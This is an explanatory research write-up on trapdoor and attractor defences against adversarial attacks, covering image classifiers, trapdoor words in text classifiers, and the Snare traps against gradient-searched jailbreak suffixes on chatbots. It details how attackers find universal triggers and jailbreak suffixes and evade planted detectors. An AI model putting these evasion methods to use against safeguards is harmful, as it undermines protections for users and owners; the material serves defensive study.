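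Shan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Carlini did not analyse the amended version, and said it was an open question whether a stronger attack could evade it.

### The 2021 re-test

Bryniarski and colleagues returned to the defence a year later, in a paper published in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They used the CIFAR-10 model that Shan and colleagues had released, and gave their attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong label and measured the overall attack success rate, which counts only attacks that fool the classifier and evade the detector.

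At 5% false positives, the attack's success rate was 100%. It stayed at 100% with a budget of about 2.5 levels per pixel instead of 8. At that size, no pixel can change by more than a tenth of the trapdoor's largest change, so the attacker can fool this model and avoid the signature with very small changes. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded the detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested three other detectors in the same way. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise the activations that attacks produce. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that works on a transformed image. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. They tested it on ImageNet photographs instead of CIFAR-10. The table gives the higher success rate where they tried two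 attacks.

| Detector | 2.5 levels, 5% false positives | 2.5 levels, 50% false positives | 8 levels, 5% false positives | 8 levels, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Steganalysis | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |

At the smaller budget, the trapdoor detector was the easiest of the four to evade. With a budget of 8 levels and a 5% false positive rate, all four detectors failed completely.

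Bryniarski and colleagues report the trapdoor result at 50% false positives inconsistently. In the text, they put the attack success rate above 99.9%, but their table lists 93% and 92% for the better attack and between 50% and 63% for the other. The higher figure fits their results at 5% false positives, so they may have stated the wrong false positive rate. The difference matters little in practice, because an owner who rejected half of all clean images would still miss more than nine in ten of the better attack's attempts.

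Which countermeasures were active matters more, and the paper leaves this unclear. It describes Shan and colleagues as ignoring the same random sample of neurons when the owner computes the signature and when the detector checks an input. An attacker with full access to the detector would know this fixed sample, so ignoring it would provide no protection. Bryniarski and colleagues do not state whether this feature was on in their test or how many neurons it ignored. They also do not mention several trapdoors per label. The "5 sets" of small squares in their description are probably the five squares that make up a single trapdoor.

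The re-test therefore confirms that the basic detector fails on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows everything about it. It does not show whether sampling new neurons for each input and using several trapdoors per label would have worked any better there than on MNIST.

### Since 2022

No one appears to have published a stronger attack on the amended image detector, or a way to repair it, between 2022 and December 2026. The 2020 figure of about 40% on MNIST is still the best available estimate of how well the countermeasures work, and it comes from the people who proposed them.

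Later work has mostly applied trapdoors to other problems. *Trap-MID* found the original patterns ineffective against attackers who reconstruct training images, and replaced them with patterns optimised to look natural. Its theorem also does not guarantee that attacks will follow the trapdoor. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) showed the same weakness in text classification by evading a trapdoor detector with inputs whose features resembled those of harmless text.

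The break has also been easy to overlook. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) credits trapdoors with significant results against adaptive attacks without mentioning that Carlini had defeated the basic version five years earlier.

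## Trapdoor words in text classifiers

Trapdoors suit universal-trigger attacks on text classifiers better than they suit attacks on images. In a universal-trigger attack, the attacker looks for a short fixed phrase that pushes the classifier towards a chosen label whatever text it appears in. In DARCY, the defence that *Bypassing DARCY Defense* evaded, the owner plants such phrases for attackers to find.

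### One phrase for every text

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, which cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding the single word "nobody" made the model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model, and it often works on other models too.

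An attacker can't change a word slightly, as one can a pixel, so the search swaps whole words. The classifier represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers. The attacker starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the", adds it to a batch of texts and computes g, the gradient of the target label's loss with respect to the embedding e of one trigger word, averaged over the batch. The best replacement is the word whose embedding e′ gives the lowest value of

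(e′ − e) · g

which estimates how much the swap would change the loss. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "the" is at (0.1, 0.2) and g is (0.5, −1.0). Replacing it with a word at (−0.4, 0.9) should lower the loss by 0.95, while a word at (0.3, 0.1) should raise it by 0.2. The attacker tries the most promising words, keeps the ones that work best and repeats the process on new batches.

An attacker working on a single image can exploit any weakness near that image, including one that would be useless on the next. Averaging over many texts removes that option, because a phrase that works on only a few of them barely lowers the total. What the attacker minimises, by choosing the phrase S, is

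− Σ log f(S + x)_L

where the sum runs over texts x that do not have the target label L, and f(S + x)_L is the probability the model gives L once S is added. An owner who plants a trapdoor minimises the same sum by adjusting the model, with S fixed at the planted phrase. Attacker and owner are therefore looking for the same thing, a pattern that works everywhere.

Despite the match, the attacker may still miss the planted phrase. Ordinary models already have universal triggers that nobody planted, so the trapdoor has to be easier to find than those. The objection that Zhang and colleagues raised to image trapdoors also applies in principle, because the search starts from "the the the" and relies on the gradients there.

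### How the owner chooses and plants the words

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2021, adapted the trapdoors of Shan and colleagues to text. In the paper's example, the owner of a sentiment classifier protects the label "positive" with the words "queen gambit". As with image trapdoors, the owner adds these words to a sample of negative texts, changes their labels to "positive" and trains the classifier on both the altered and original texts. The trained model still classifies "a dull, lifeless film" as negative, but it classifies "queen gambit a dull, lifeless film" as positive.

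The owner chooses the words with a search of their own. They first train the model for one pass through the data, so that it has a rough idea of the labels. They then pick words one at a time for each label, using two criteria:

- Fidelity: adding the word to texts from other classes should move the model's last-layer output away from what is typical of those classes. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the positive label because its meaning works against the label the model has to learn.
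- Class-awareness: words that protect the same label should have similar embeddings, and words that protect different labels should lie far apart. Otherwise two nearly identical words could teach the model opposite labels.

At each step, the owner takes a random sample of words that satisfy the distance limits and keeps the one with the best fidelity. Finding five words per label took about 14 seconds for film reviews and 96 seconds for a larger news dataset. Random words sometimes worked too, but in some tests the recurrent networks trained on them classified clean text badly.

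Finally, the owner trains a second network to recognise texts that carry a trapdoor. It takes the output of the classifier's last layer as input and learns from the clean and altered texts. Searching for the planted words would miss attackers who end up with similar words instead. Le and colleagues altered only about 10% of the eligible texts in most tests, because a detector trained on many more could memorise the exact words and so miss similar ones. One network covers every label, whereas the image defence compares activations with a separate signature for each trapdoor.

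Le and colleagues recommend several trapdoors per label because an attacker who notices a single strong one can avoid it.

### Tests on ordinary triggers

Le and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a text word by word, a convolutional network (CNN) scans it for short runs of words, and BERT is a much larger transformer already trained on a large amount of text. The datasets were Movie Reviews, the Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of subjective and objective sentences, and AG News, which has four topics. Without a defence, a single two-word trigger cut the CNN's accuracy on Movie Reviews below 2%.

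With five trapdoors per label, the detector caught 95.4% to 100% of the examples from unaware attackers. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 11.0% and averaged 3.1% across the full results, although Le and colleagues describe the average as below 1%. When *Bypassing DARCY Defense* repeated the test, the detector caught 85% to 100% of the examples, and its false positive rate averaged 16%. The table compares the false positive rates.

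| Dataset | RNN, original | RNN, repeat | CNN, original | CNN, repeat | BERT, original | BERT, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1.0% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Subjectivity | 1.2% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 6.2% | 26.5% |
| SST | 0.8% | 29.0% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| AG News | 6.8% | 41.3% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 27.5% |

The repeat test was run by researchers who were building an attack on DARCY and had little reason to tune the detector carefully. Even so, an owner should not count on the original rates.

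A simpler defence did nearly as well in several of the original tests. The owner attacks their own model several times and trains a detector on the resulting triggers, without planting trapdoors. It caught between 87.5% and 99.6% of the adversarial examples on Movie Reviews, the subjectivity data and AG News. It caught only 37% to 68% on SST, probably because that dataset has so many natural triggers that a few self-attacks miss most of them. Planting trapdoors seems to help most when an attacker has many natural triggers to choose from.

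Small numbers of trapdoors had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Le and colleagues report an average gain of 0.34% in F1, a score that combines precision with the share of each class that the model finds. But their full results suggest that five trapdoors per label lowered F1 by about 0.4 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.8 to +1.5 points, assuming that the F1 scores they list beside one of the rival detectors belong to models without trapdoors. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* reports a larger loss with more trapdoors. Adding 50 to a CNN reduced its accuracy by about 35%.

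Le and colleagues also tested a CNN that separates real news from fake. A three-word trigger cut its accuracy from 75% to 5% on real articles and to 16% on fake ones. In a study with 78 people, the trigger hardly affected how readable the articles seemed. With three trapdoors, the detector identified up to 99% of these attacks.

### Attackers who avoid the planted words

An attacker can avoid a trapdoor without knowing that it exists. In one test, the attacker ignored the 20 most promising words at each step of the search. With one trapdoor per label, the detector caught at most about half of the adversarial examples in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and only 1.6% for BERT on SST. With five trapdoors per label, it caught at least 85% in eleven combinations and 71.5% in the twelfth.

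These rates count every attempt, including triggers that failed to fool the classifier, and ignoring the best words is likely to produce more failures. Even ordinary triggers sometimes had little effect. In the repeat test, they lowered BERT's accuracy on the subjectivity data only from 93.1% to 85.4%, so most of the attacks the detector caught there had failed.

A more informed attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors but cannot see the detector. This attacker runs the search ten times, treats the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, trains an imitation detector on them and looks for triggers that the imitation accepts. Against one trapdoor per label, this reduced the detection rate almost to zero. With more than five, the detection rate was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was over 98%. Le and colleagues explain that the searches keep finding the same few planted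 words, so the attacker does not learn about the others.

The trapdoor words for one label have similar embeddings, so finding one gives a hint about where the rest are. An attacker might do better by ruling out every word near those already found, but none of the scenarios that Le and colleagues describe includes this.

An attacker who combined the imitation detector with ignoring candidates lowered the detection rate by as much as 20% when each label had five trapdoors or fewer. Fifteen trapdoors per label stopped an attacker who ignored ten candidates. Against an attacker who ignored 30 of the 40 candidates, Le and colleagues recommended 30 trapdoors per label, but that many might already reduce accuracy noticeably.

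As with images, substitute models inherited the trapdoors at least partly on every dataset except SST. Deleting the smallest half of a CNN's weights to remove the trapdoors damaged the classifier more than the defence. F1 fell by 30.5% on average, while the detector's AUC stayed around 0.93 on three of the four datasets.

Detection fell sharply when attackers had access to the detector, however many trapdoors the owner had planted, because they could search directly for triggers that it missed. The image defence failed in a similar way once attackers could compute the signature. In 2024, *Bypassing DARCY Defense* reported triggers that often evaded a detector with five trapdoors per label and still misled the classifier.

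An attacker can also alter each text separately instead of looking for a universal phrase. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* tested three such attacks, which replace or misspell important words, and DARCY's AUC against them was about 0.50 on every model and dataset. Le and colleagues designed DARCY only for universal triggers, so these attacks fall outside its intended use. The result also fits the earlier argument, since these attackers don't need a pattern that works on every text.

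Universal triggers have become harder to spot. The early ones are ungrammatical, and simple rules can catch them, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced phrases that look natural to people. An attacker who accepts only natural phrases might skip many planted words, but Le and colleagues tested only the original search and variations on it.

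### Traps for jailbreak searches

The closest recent counterpart is *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which protects chatbots against jailbreak suffixes. A jailbreak suffix is a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker adds to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. Attackers often find one by swapping tokens according to the gradient, much as they find universal triggers. *Snare* plants 100 traps made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text. Attacks should then either fail or produce a suffix containing trap tokens, which the owner can recognise.

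DARCY's training only lowers the loss once the planted words are present, but Snare's also constrains the gradient that leads there. For each trap token v*, one term in the training loss is

max(0, G(v*) − min G(v) + δ)

where G(v) is the gradient's estimate for swapping in token v, lower values look better to the attacker, and the minimum runs over all other tokens. Du and colleagues set δ to 0.19. If the trap token scores −0.30 and the best alternative −0.25, the penalty is 0.14, and it disappears only once the trap token's score is at least 0.19 lower than any other. This addresses the gap between low loss and useful gradients, at least for the requests and suffixes used in training. Another term trains the model to give a harmless answer without refusing when a trap is present, because some attacks stop as soon as the refusals do.

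Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three open models, using 100 harmful requests for each attack on each model. Without a defence, 53% of attempts succeeded. With Snare, 124 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, or about 8%. Of those successes, 109 (88%) contained trap tokens and could be traced, which left about 1% of all attempts successful and untraced. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacks failing rather than from tracing. The 88% tracing rate also depends heavily on one attack, which produced 91 of the successes, all traced. For the other four attacks, the owner could trace 18 of 33 successes.

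Training and testing both drew on the same collection of 100 harmful requests, so the defence may work less well on unfamiliar ones. The tracing rule could also raise many false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which by itself allows up to a fifth of ordinary prompts to be flagged. They used a threshold of zero, which flags any prompt with even one trap token.

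The adaptive tests were small. An attacker who knew every trap token and avoided them all failed on all 25 requests, even with 4,000 search steps. But the same attack had succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%) without a defence, so it was weak to begin with. This attacker's suffixes contained no trap tokens, so the owner could not have traced any that succeeded.

Snare covers only attacks that search for a suffix step by step, and Du and colleagues exclude attackers who simply rephrase the request. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to give useless answers as bait if a jailbreak succeeds, but this does not steer the attacker's search for an input. No one appears to have published a trapdoor that steers input changes in a vision-language model, where an attacker could alter the image, the text or both.

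## How attractors are defined and built from watermark decoders

An attractor is a point in image space that an attack's gradient points towards from everywhere nearby. This gradient direction is a requirement for attractors, much as it is for the trap tokens in Snare, but not for trapdoors. Zhang and colleagues proposed attractors for image classifiers in 2020, in the same paper as their counterexample to trapdoors. They published the paper at the security conference AsiaCCS in 2022.

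### Gradients that point to a planted image

Suppose an attack follows the gradient of some objective L, such as the loss for one label. A point x₀ is a μ-attractor for L if it has a surrounding region, its basin, in which every other point x satisfies

cos(∇L(x), x₀ − x) > 1 − μ

The vector x₀ − x runs from the current image to the attractor, so the cosine measures how closely the gradient points toward the attractor. At μ = 0.2 the cosine has to exceed 0.8, which means the angle between the two is less than 37 degrees. A short step along the gradient then brings the attack closer to the attractor by at least 0.8 times the length of the step.

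For example, suppose an attacker tries to raise L = 10 − a² − 4b² on a two-pixel image, where a and b are the pixels' brightnesses, measured from some middle grey so that they can be negative. The peak is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2a, −8b). At (2, 0) the gradient is (−4, 0), which points straight at the peak. At (2, 1) the gradient is (−4, −8), but the peak lies in the direction (−2, −1), so the cosine between the two is 16/20 = 0.8. No point in the plane has a lower cosine, so the peak is a μ-attractor for every μ above 0.2, and its basin is the whole plane. It is not a 0.1-attractor, because the cosine stays at 0.8 all along the line from (2, 1) to the peak. In a model with many attractors, a basin ends where the gradient starts to point at a different one.

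Targeted attacks lower a loss and untargeted attacks raise one, so the model needs attractors for both L and −L, which form a mixture of peaks and dips. In an earlier version of the paper, *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) compare the attractors to potholes and humps on an otherwise smooth slope. They hope the attractors will either cause the search to get stuck or lead it to places the owner can recognise.

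The definition works for any objective, and the paper considers two. One is the ordinary training loss, which depends on the soft label, the probability that the model gives to a label. FGSM, PGD and most other white-box attacks use it. The other suits attackers who see only the model's final answers. For a label t and a radius r, the local density at x is

H(x) = share of the points within distance r of x that the model labels t

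If the model labels 30 of 1,000 random neighbours of a cat picture "dog", the local density for "dog" is 0.03. An attacker who can only send queries could estimate this density and move towards images where it is higher. Zhang and colleagues classify SPSA as an attack that works from the decision boundary, but SPSA compares losses, so the soft-label objective probably describes it better.

### Adding a watermark decoder to the classifier

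To catch attacks on any image, the owner needs an attractor close to every image. Zhang and colleagues noticed that digital watermarking already supplies them. A watermark is a message hidden in an image by slightly changing its pixels, for example to identify the copyright holder. A good scheme can hide any of its messages in any image without visible damage, so every image has a nearby watermarked version for each message. A decoder that scores how strongly an image carries a message has a peak at each of these versions.

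Nobody hides a message in the images that the service receives. The owner picks one message per label, builds a decoder W for those messages and adds its scores to the output of the ordinary classifier C:

M(x) = (C(x) + W(x)) / ‖C(x) + W(x)‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so the combined scores again add up to 1. The attacker sees only M. An attacker who raises the combined score for "dog" is likely to raise the decoder's score for the "dog" message too, and so unknowingly add part of the watermark to the image. Lowering the combined score for "cat" also tends to erase the "cat" message.

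The table gives invented scores for a picture of a cat, before and after an attack that aims for "dog".

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, clean image | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Decoder, clean image | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Combined, clean image | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Classifier, after the attack | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Decoder, after the attack | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Combined, after the attack | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

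The attack succeeds against the combined model, but the decoder's scores are now much further apart than they were on the clean image. The owner can run the decoder separately and will check for this wider gap.

A plain sum also avoids the weakness of the gated counterexample, in which a switch close to zero on clean images could remove the trapdoor's influence. The gradient of C + W is ∇C + ∇W, so the decoder contributes its full gradient everywhere. The owner does not have to retrain the classifier and can choose a watermarking scheme with more messages for a model with more labels. But the point where the two outputs are added is easy to spot, and an attacker with white-box access who finds it can discard W and attack C alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the owner to write the decoder as a neural network and obfuscate the combined model.

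### How a decoder reads a message

Spread-spectrum watermarking is the simplest scheme. Each message m is a random-looking pattern with one number per pixel, and an image's owner hides the message by adding a faint copy of the pattern to the image. The decoder multiplies the image and the pattern pixel by pixel and adds up the products to get a score. For a four-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the score is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.2. Adding 0.05 times the pattern to the image raises the score to 0.4. The score for a second pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), stays at −0.2 because the two patterns are orthogonal.

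The image in this example already scored 0.2 without the faint pattern, which later added another 0.2. *Quantization Index Modulation Methods for Digital Watermarking and Information Embedding of Multimedia* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) identified this interference from the image itself as the main limit of spread-spectrum methods when the decoder does not have the original image. The interference is often much larger than the signal that carries the message. Spread-spectrum methods are still in use, however. *SpreadMark* (2026) spreads each bit of a message over the whole image as a fixed pseudo-random pattern, and recovers it with a secret codebook after suppressing the image's own contribution.

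Spread-spectrum decoding also has the drawback for attractors that its score is linear, so the score has no peaks and its gradient is the same pattern at every image. An attacker who follows the gradient moves in one fixed direction until the pixels reach black or white. This is close to what a trapdoor does in a linear classifier, and it hardly fits the idea of attractors scattered among the images.

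Zhang and colleagues used quantisation index modulation (QIM), the alternative that Chen and Wornell had proposed. QIM divides the brightness scale into steps of size h, with codewords for the bit 0 at 0.5h, 2.5h and so on, and codewords for the bit 1 at 1.5h, 3.5h and so on. To hide a bit in a pixel, QIM changes the pixel's brightness to the nearest codeword for that bit. With a step of 64, the codewords for 0 are at 32 and 160 and those for 1 are at 96 and 224. A pixel with a brightness of 100 is 4 levels from the nearest codeword for 1 and 60 from the nearest codeword for 0.

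An ordinary QIM decoder finds the nearest codeword and outputs its bit, as *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) describes. For the pixel of 100 it would read a 1. Such an answer jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between codewords and is flat everywhere else, so it would give an attacker no gradient to follow. The attractor decoder keeps the distances instead. A message now has one bit per pixel, and the distance between an image x and a message m is the weighted sum

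Q(x, m) = Σ αᵢ · q(xᵢ, mᵢ)

where q is the distance from pixel i to the nearest codeword for its bit and αᵢ is a fixed weight. If two pixels of 100 have the bits 1 and 0 and both weights are 1, the distance is 4 + 60 = 64. Darkening the first pixel by one level lowers the distance by 1, and so does brightening the second. The gradient therefore leads both pixels to their codewords.

The decoder then converts the distance r = Q(x, m) into a score:

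S(r) = A₂ · tanh((A₀r − A₁) / (1 + A₁ − A₀r))

A₀ and A₁ shift and stretch the distances into a range from 0 to 1, and A₂ caps the score. An image that carries the message should get a high score, so A₀ must be negative; otherwise the score would rise with the distance. The paper's wording reverses this, describing the distance as high and the score as low for an image that contains the message. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, resolve this discrepancy by mapping larger distances to smaller scores.

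QIM largely removes the interference that affects spread-spectrum decoding. For the pixel with value 100, the distances 4 and 60 add up to the step of 64, and the same holds for any pixel that is not near the black or white end of the scale. A message of random bits is therefore half a step away on average, whatever the picture shows. If distances at a step of 3 behave like random numbers between 0 and 3, their average over the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image will almost always lie between 1.45 and 1.55. An attack that moves every number only 0.3 levels closer to the message lowers the average to about 1.2, far outside that range. Each message also has dips, which are points that repel, because its score is lowest when every pixel sits on a codeword for the opposite bit.

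The experiments used two step sizes, 3 and 128. At a step of 3, few pixels need to move more than 3 levels to reach a codeword, and none more than 4.5, so a complete watermark lies within the common budget of 8 levels. At a step of 128, each bit has a single codeword, 64 for 0 and 192 for 1. A pixel with value 100 would have to move 36 or 92 levels, which is beyond the 8-level budget. But the slope points the same way over that distance, so it still influences an attacker who takes large steps or averages the gradient over a neighbourhood to smooth out the small bumps.

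### Patterns that change with the image

A trapdoor is the same pattern for all images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker might expose it by averaging the changes that an attack makes to many images. Suppose an attacker runs a targeted attack on 400 images. At one pixel, the trapdoor adds a change of 4 levels every time, and each image adds a random change of about 10 levels. In the average, the random part shrinks to about 0.5 levels, while the 4 levels remain. Watermarking researchers know the averaging attack well, because it recovers any pattern that an owner adds unchanged to many pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on a trapdoored model.

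With QIM, the change depends on the pixel's starting value. At a step of 64, a pixel that should carry the bit 1 moves down 4 levels if it starts at 100, up 16 if it starts at 80, and down 34 if it starts at 130. Over many images these changes largely cancel, so the plain average reveals little.

This protection is probably weaker than the comparison suggests, since the message behind the movements is the same for every image. An attacker who suspects QIM and guesses the step can divide each pixel value by twice the step and keep the remainder. At a step of 64, the codewords 96 and 224 both leave 96, and the codewords 32 and 160 both leave 32. The remainders from many attacked images would drift towards one of these two values at each pixel and reveal the message. The definition of an attractor doesn't require any shared structure, but attractors built from a decoder with one fixed message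 per label have it.

### Small scores with steep slopes

The decoder has to steer attacks without changing the model's predictions on clean images. It can do both because accuracy depends on the size of the decoder's scores, while an attack depends on how fast those scores change as the image changes.

If moving a picture of a cat 80 brightness levels in some direction lowers the classifier's probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.50, the slope is 0.005 per level. A decoder score that rises or falls by 0.06 every 3 levels, staying between 0 and 0.06, has a slope of 0.02 per level, four times as steep. Adding this score to the classifier's output changes it by at most 0.06, which is too little to change a confident classification, but an attacker who looks only at the slope will follow the decoder.

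On 10,000 MNIST test images, Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier had much larger outputs than the decoder but much smaller gradients. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Trapdoors for every label had reduced accuracy somewhat more, although on different networks.

The gradients come from clean images, where the classifier contributes least because its output is almost flat when it is confident. With two labels, the slope of the probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. If nothing else changes, the classifier's gradient is 250 times as large when the attack reaches the boundary between the labels. The measurement therefore shows that the decoder controls the first steps of an attack on MNIST. Whether it still does near the boundary depends on how much larger its gradient was than the classifier's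 at the start.

### Do the gradients meet the definition?

Larger gradients do not necessarily point towards attractors, so Zhang and colleagues also checked their direction. For each of the 10,000 MNIST images, they found the nearest attractor and its label t, then computed the cosine between the direction to that attractor and the direction in which an attack targeting t would move. The cosine was above 0.8 with the decoder in place and lower on the original classifier, with little overlap between the two sets of values.

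The shape of a QIM decoder may explain much of this figure. If all the weights are equal, the gradient of the distance has the same size in every pixel, however far that pixel is from its codeword. The cosine between this gradient and the direction of the watermarked image then works out as

cosine = average distance / root-mean-square distance

For distances spread evenly between 0 and h, the average is h/2 and the root mean square is h/√3, which gives a ratio of 0.87. The classifier's own gradient and the other messages would usually reduce this a little.

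The same formula shows that the construction does not fully meet the definition, which requires a high cosine at every point in the basin. Moving one of the 784 pixels in a watermarked MNIST image well away from its codeword, and the others very slightly, gives a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.04. Such points exist arbitrarily close to every attractor, so a pure QIM decoder of this kind satisfies the strict definition only for μ above about 0.96. Real images are seldom like this, since their pixels lie at many different distances from the codewords. A looser requirement, that the cosine be high at most points an attack is likely to visit, would describe the defence better.

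Zhang and colleagues conclude from their measurement that basins with μ below 0.2 cover the sample space. This conclusion is too strong for two other reasons. They tested clean digits, while an attack works mostly on altered ones. They also tested the direction that a targeted attack takes, but not the dips, which untargeted attacks move toward.

The result for local density was much weaker. At μ = 0.9, a randomly chosen image had just over a 50% chance of lying in an attractor's basin. That value of μ requires a cosine of only 0.1, or an angle of up to 84 degrees, so a short step towards higher density may bring the attacker closer to the attractor by only a tenth of the step's length. The effect is still larger than chance, because in 784 dimensions the cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.03 and exceeds 0.1 only about once in 400 tries.

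Attractors have a weaker pull on attackers who see only hard labels, because the owner keeps the decoder's scores small so that they rarely change the model's answer. The decoder affects the labels these attackers see only where two labels are nearly tied. Around most clean images, every neighbour gets the same label, so the density for any other label is zero and the attacker has no slope to follow. Raising the cap A₂ would strengthen the attractors against these attackers but reduce the model's accuracy.

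### Detecting an attack and recovering the label

The detector ignores the classifier and looks only at the decoder's scores, w = W(x). It flags the input if any of three conditions holds:

- The largest score is above a threshold U. This suggests a targeted attack, which has written the message of its chosen label into the image.
- The smallest score is below a threshold L. This suggests an untargeted attack, which has erased the message of the true label.
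- The standard deviation of the scores is above a threshold σ₀. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that someone has run a search on the combined model.

In the earlier table, the clean image has decoder scores of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.008. After the attack, the scores are 0.00, 0.10 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.041. With thresholds of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02, the clean image passes and the attacked one meets all three conditions.

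Unlike the owner of a trapdoored model, the owner here sets the thresholds by comparing clean images with adversarial ones. Part of the detector's performance may therefore come from tuning on attacks similar to those used to test it, although three thresholds can hold little information about specific attacks.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to use the detector. In the first, the attacker has the combined model but does not know that a check will follow. They give the example of an insurer whose website lets customers test photographs on a classifier before submitting a final version. A dishonest customer could use these tests to search for an adversarial example, and the insurer would run the detector only on the submitted picture. In the second, the owner merges the detector with the model, and attackers see the results of both. Attackers can then adapt to the detector, but they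 have to satisfy more conditions at once.

Unlike the trapdoor detector, the analyser also tries to restore the correct answer. If it flags an image, it returns the label with the lowest decoder score:

recovered label = arg min W(x)

In the table this is "cat", which is right. The rule has a clear basis for untargeted attacks, because they push the true label down relative to all the others.

The case for targeted attacks is less secure. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores are normalised and the true label starts with the largest one, so the cheapest way to promote "dog" is to lower "cat" at the same time. This depends on the attacker's objective. CW tries to put the target's score above that of its strongest rival, which at first is the true label, so the attack does push that label down in particular. An attacker who minimises the cross-entropy of the combined scores minimises

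−ln(s_dog / (s_cat + s_dog + s_horse))

where each s is a classifier score plus a decoder score. Lowering the decoder's score for "cat" by 0.01 reduces this loss exactly as much as lowering the score for "horse" by 0.01. The attack then has no particular reason to erase the "cat" message, and the lowest score could belong to any label except "dog". That may be why, on CIFAR-10, the rule restored the correct label for 98% of the detected CW examples and 95% of those from Elastic Net, which uses the same kind of objective, but for only 11% to 62% with the other six targeted attacks.

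## How well attractors hold, and where they fail

Attractors stopped nearly all attacks by people who unknowingly followed the planted gradients. Zhang and colleagues tested ten untargeted and eight targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they gave the attacker more information or another source of gradients, attacks succeeded more often, in some tests nearly half the time or more.

### Attackers who follow the planted gradients

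In the main tests, the attacker had the gradients of the combined model but did not know that it contained a watermark decoder or that a detector would check the result. The decoder used QIM, and the detector's false positive rate was 5%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for nine of the attacks, with the overall attack success rate in the last column.

| Attack | Fools the undefended classifier | Fools the combined model | Fools it and evades the detector |
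|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.7% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 100% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| SPSA | 90.2% | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| CW | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 99.5% | 1.9% |
| Elastic Net | 100% | 77.5% | 2.2% |
| Momentum FGSM, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Momentum FGSM, targeted | 100% | 100% | 10.4% |
| OptMargin | 100% | 100% | 18.1% |

Momentum FGSM takes many small steps and follows a running average of the gradients. OptMargin looks for an adversarial example that stays misclassified under a little random noise. On MNIST, OptMargin succeeded in 11.8% of attempts, and no other attack exceeded 0.6%.

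Most of the more successful attacks average over several points, so small bumps in the score affect them less. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this for momentum by giving more weight to the larger of the decoder's two quantisation steps. They chose these settings by experiment and had no general method for finding good ones.

FGSM, PGD and the momentum attacks could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 25.5 brightness levels, about three times the usual budget of 8, which the main tests do not include. The larger budget makes the classifier easier to fool, but may also make the attack easier to detect, because larger changes can move the image further towards a message. CW and DeepFool look for small changes, so their low success rates are some evidence that the detector does not depend on large ones.

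The detector also worked at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which the main trapdoor results don't cover. At that rate, the overall success rates of DeepFool (2.0%) and OptMargin (18.9%) on CIFAR-10 barely changed, but that of the targeted momentum attack rose from 10.4% to 18.9%. In the earlier example of 100 adversarial images among 100,000, the lower false positive rate would reduce false alarms from 4,995 to about 500.

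### Figures quoted from other papers

Zhang and colleagues compared attractors with four other detectors using published results, without running those detectors themselves. They took the trapdoor results from Shan and colleagues and the rest from DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's overall success rate was 1.9% against attractors, compared with 78.5% against MagNet, 90.8% against LID and 98.5% against feature squeezing.

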